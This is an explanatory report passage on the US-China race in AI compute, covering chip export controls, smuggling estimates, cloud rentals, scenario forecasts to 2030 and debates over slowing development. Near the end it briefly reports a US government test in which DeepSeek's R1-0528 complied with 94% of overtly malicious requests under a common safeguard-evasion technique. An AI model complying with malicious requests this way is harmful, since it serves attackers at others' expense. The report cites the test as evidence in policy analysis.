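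Statistics offices do not yet separately measure the work AI does without a person assigned to it. They could ask companies how many such tasks AI completes, what those tasks would have cost in wages, and how spending on AI compares with payroll. If a company's output kept growing while it spent more on computing and employed fewer people, that would be some evidence that AI was replacing workers, though the company might instead have outsourced the work. Until surveys in both countries collect these figures, estimates of the AI workforce have to rely on counts of chips and tokens.

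## Scenarios and forecasts to 2030

A scenario model takes a few inputs, such as today's stock of chips, future production and the rules on trade, and calculates what would follow from them. For compute, the core of such a model is simple bookkeeping:

compute next year = compute this year + chips made at home + chips imported or smuggled + change in rented compute − chips retired

Most of the uncertainty in these forecasts comes from their inputs. Modellers have to assume how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China will make in 2029 and what the next American president will let it buy, because nobody knows either. Policy can overturn such assumptions within weeks. On 26 October 2026, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, reported a forecast that the compute Chinese companies rent abroad would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents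 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Three weeks later, the United States issued its rule on remote access.

### Rhodium Group's two paths

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two American policies. On the first path, President Trump makes deals with China and lets its companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. On the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce limits on remote access and smuggling, and withdraw the licences for H200 exports. Rhodium Group divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent:

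| Path | Gap in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The difference between 7 and 12 in 2027 comes mainly from foreign chips, because Chinese factories cannot expand much by then. Strict enforcement changes remote access, smuggling and H200 sales at once, so it is impossible to tell from the 12 how much each of them matters.

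Inverting the ratios makes the 2030 figures easier to interpret. If American compute is 100, China has 20 or 33 on the first path and 6 or 20 on the second. Fast growth in Chinese output therefore adds about 14 on either path, and access to American chips also adds about 14, however fast Chinese output grows. The two assumptions matter about equally. A gap of 17 requires both to go badly for China, a gap of 3 requires both to go well, and either one alone gives a gap of 5. (This treats American compute as the same on both paths, which may not be quite true.)

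Fast growth in Chinese AI chip output would depend mainly on memory. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027. If Huawei got all of that capacity, it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year, far more than Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could support.

Strict enforcement is also an assumption, and the present scale of smuggling suggests it would be hard to achieve. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, or about a million H100s at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip of xAI's original Colossus. Part of its evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that discrepancy could have causes other than smuggling, since China records where a server was made, Taiwan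 records where it went first, and the category includes ordinary servers. The price is a better clue, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers.

The November rule already seems to be having some effect. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related projects. But Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

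Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely follow a muddled path between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department directed the writing of the November rule, has forecast that the United States will have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). The American share is about 72% today. Even if Bessent is right, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would depend on China's share of the remaining 20%. It would be 8:1 if China had half and 16:1 if China had a quarter.

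### What large H200 sales would add

Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the effect of sales on the gap is easy to calculate. The table below uses ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's figures for each country's stock of AI chips, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's and Nvidia's chip production in 2026. The sales figures are illustrative.

| H200s sold to China | Stock inside China | American stock ÷ Chinese stock | Nvidia's remaining 2026 output ÷ China's new supply |
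|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 million | 8.0 | 26 |
| 300,000 | 2.1 million | 6.9 | 19 |
| 1 million | 2.8 million | 5.1 | 12 |
| 2 million | 3.8 million | 3.8 | 7 |

A million H200s would add more compute than Huawei's total production in 2026, and the table understates their value for inference. Under the 50% cap, however, Nvidia would first have to ship at least 2 million H200s to American users, which becomes harder as those users move to newer chips.

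Sales on this scale look unlikely for now. In late November, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, described a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. It quoted an analyst as saying that companies planning to use H200s for inference would have to revise their plans.

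### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic uses scenarios differently, to argue for a policy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two futures in which transformative AI has arrived.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models and sped up the adoption of AI in democracies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China does not have something similar until 2029 or 2030.

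In the second scenario, the United States has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster across its economy and armed forces, which more than makes up for its slightly weaker models. It also wins customers abroad. Because Chinese companies can get American chips for use at home, Huawei and Alibaba can put older Chinese chips into cheap data centres in other countries.

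The two scenarios leave out some plausible combinations. Tight controls might coexist with fast Chinese adoption, or American models might keep a long lead even if chips continue to get past the controls.

Anthropic claims that acting now might "lock in" the lead of 12 to 24 months, but gives no calculation for it. The lag formula from the theory section offers a rough test. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold:

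lag = ln 11 ÷ ln 24 = 0.75 years, or about 9 months

Chips alone would therefore not produce the lag Anthropic claims. The lag would be 12 months if new methods also reached China six months late, and 16 months if they arrived a year late. A lag of 24 months would require a delay of more than two years. The lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible if American companies can protect their methods and stop distillation. The upper end requires either much slower progress or a lead that compounds.

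Anthropic would gain commercially from its proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was already winning the AI race and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Could a temporary lead last?

The argument for a lasting lead is that more chips speed up research, and that this effect grows as AI does more of the work and each model helps build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

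In its full form, recursive self-improvement would mean that models build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group says this is not yet possible but may be close. Anthropic and its allies expect it to give the leader a decisive advantage, while Huang and others regard it as one more step in ordinary progress.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in compute because researchers can do only some of the work in parallel. Tadepalli's equation gives a similar result, 1.8, for laboratories with equal research labour.

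This holds only if the follower has to invent everything itself. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can acquire it by distilling models, stealing their parameters or copying secret methods. He also says that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. A lasting lead would therefore depend on security as well as chips.

Since 2023 there has been little sign that the American lead reinforces itself. American developers have had far more compute throughout, yet their lead averaged seven months through 2025 and did not grow steadily. In November 2026 Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution publication, put the lead at six to nine months and the American compute advantage at about sevenfold. This fits the simple lag formula, which includes no feedback.

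But AI did little of the research for most of that period, so any strong feedback would be very recent. If such feedback exists, the lag should start to exceed what the compute gap alone would explain, although a crackdown on distillation could also cause that.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei now wants AI companies to slow down. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would give researchers time to make them much safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and coordination with China, while "holding the line on export controls".

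According to Rhodium Group, people who want speed limits on AI development also have reason to want the strictest possible chip export controls, because China catches up if only the United States slows down.

If American models are eight months ahead and American progress slows to half its former pace, while Chinese developers continue at the pace both countries had before, the lead would disappear in 16 months. A 24-month lead would last four years. These estimates probably overstate how quickly the lead would shrink, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and methods and would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

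Parrack thinks the United States can afford to slow down even with a lead of a few months, because its real advantage is in compute. An American laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips as its Chinese rival could match the rival's research with 29% of them, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Nationally, Parrack assumes an advantage of nine to one. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over for everything else:

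(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

The disadvantage of slowing down might also be smaller than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

The nine-to-one advantage depends partly on export controls, so Parrack's case for slowing down is also a case for keeping them. The comparison between single laboratories is less secure, because four similar Chinese laboratories would have more compute than the American leader if they pooled their chips. Parrack discusses this objection. One estimate is that OpenAI alone has as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry, and if that is right, the objection matters less.

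### Would sales keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of selling chips to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 but returned less than two weeks later. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board voted unanimously for his return and said that input from the US government had made it confident that he posed no national security risk.

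Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the United States benefits most when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and like-minded people in the technology industry believe that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Nvidia would also earn a great deal from sales to China.

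The argument has some merit, since the controls have sent customers to Huawei. IFP, which opposes large sales, acknowledges that limited sales could in theory make it harder for Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent to compete with American companies worldwide. In Tao's article, the industry analyst Ma Jihua says that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up China's shift to domestic chips.

But the Chinese government does not want to depend on American chips. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 and held up the H200, and it would presumably limit imports again if they threatened Huawei. Sales may also do little to slow Chinese chipmakers. Anthropic cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the concern that imports would slow the country's progress towards self-sufficiency. This is weak evidence, because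 it is one executive's opinion and Anthropic chose it, but if the executive is right, China would get both the imported chips and its own chip industry. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes a related worry, that American companies might be financing the Chinese capabilities meant to replace them.

Dependence on American chips does not guarantee success for American AI either. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that America's strength in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

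Renting chips to Chinese developers gives the United States more leverage than selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer, while chips already sold to China keep working. The argument for keeping China dependent on American technology therefore supports Rhodium Group's first path better than it supports unrestricted H200 sales. However, Chinese developers can train models on the rented chips and keep those models if they lose access.

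Much of the disagreement is about timing. Sceptics argue, according to a brief by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), that if the most important advances in AI take ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom the brief quotes, expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run unless AI has a major effect soon.

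The case for export controls looks stronger for the years before 2030. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the controls constrain the improvements Huawei most needs, making it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to have about 17.5 times the rated speed of Huawei's best. Any Chinese independence in chips that the controls hasten would mostly come after 2030.

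### Retaliation, racing and cooperation

China could also retaliate against tighter chip controls by restricting raw materials that foreign manufacturers need. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI industry into eight layers and compares China with a group of advanced economies in each. It rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, and the advanced economies as dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital services. Rhodium Group's compute scenarios do not by themselves show what Chinese restrictions on materials would cost the American economy.

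Some critics worry that seeking a decisive lead will make the competition more dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to overwhelming American superiority, and how a small lead in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. A government that expects to fall permanently behind might take greater risks to avoid it. The leader also has a reason to hurry if it fears that its opportunity is temporary. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, write that democracies have only a "narrow window" to pull ahead.

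Anthropic believes that a close race pushes companies to release models with less testing, while a large lead gives the United States more influence over AI safety in China. It points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

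These figures are a good reason to worry about the safeguards on Chinese models, but they are not evidence that a larger American lead would make China more cooperative. A lead over China would not necessarily make American companies careful either. They are already ahead, and Amodei still thinks they are moving too fast, partly because they compete with one another.

Controls and cooperation can at least coexist. According to Amodei, the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But that was before the November rule, when the United States was willing to license H200 sales, so this is weak evidence of what China would agree to under strict enforcement.

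China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the remote-access rule, saying it interfered with normal trade and destabilised the semiconductor supply chain. Chinese experts are often more candid about the effects. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to "persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. Xiang thinks China could still equal or surpass the United States in making useful AI cheap and widely available. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of government policy. If they are right, the country with the best models would not necessarily gain more from AI, even if its lead were wide.

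### How earlier forecasts have fared

In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such AI was likely if the trend of AI improving with computing power lasted "a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The original period is not over, but the middle of his range is now about a year later. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview, judges that progress has roughly matched Amodei's expectations, give or take a year or two, and has been faster in coding.

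Amodei also predicted that China's access to millions of chips would decide whether the world became "unipolar", with powerful AI only in the United States and its allies, or "bipolar", with powerful AI in China too. China has millions of chips if H20s and Ascends are counted, but they are weak and spread across many companies. Amodei did not specify how good the chips had to be or whether one developer had to control them, so his prediction is hard to score.

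The prediction about smuggling has been less accurate. Amodei wrote that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Nanos and colleagues used only public trade statistics and counted at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in 2026. The trade left traces, as Amodei's reasoning implies, but the authorities did not stop it in time.

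Amodei guessed that the major American companies had at most two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected the gap to grow greatly. By October 2025, OpenAI's compute for inference alone was almost ten times what DeepSeek reportedly had in total when Amodei wrote. Unless DeepSeek has acquired far more chips than is publicly known, the gap has grown as he expected.

The number of strong Chinese developers has also grown. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have since joined it.

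Predictions that Chinese models would catch up with American ones in 2025, including one in the RAND commentary on Chinese models, were premature by Epoch AI's index, which shows Chinese models at least four months behind throughout 2023 to 2025. But user votes showed a much smaller gap, and as late as August 2026 Goujon and colleagues rated the two countries' models as equal. RAND's other claim, that a shortage of compute would still hold China back after its models caught up, remains untested.

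Forecasts of chip production, by contrast, have been too low. Blablová and Rahman were right in 2025 that China was not about to overtake the West in compute, but they cited a reported Huawei target of 400,000 Ascend 910 chips for that year, plus possible newer models. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made twice that many Ascend chips. However, Huawei will not have its stockpiles of foreign parts to help it reach the higher output in Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030.
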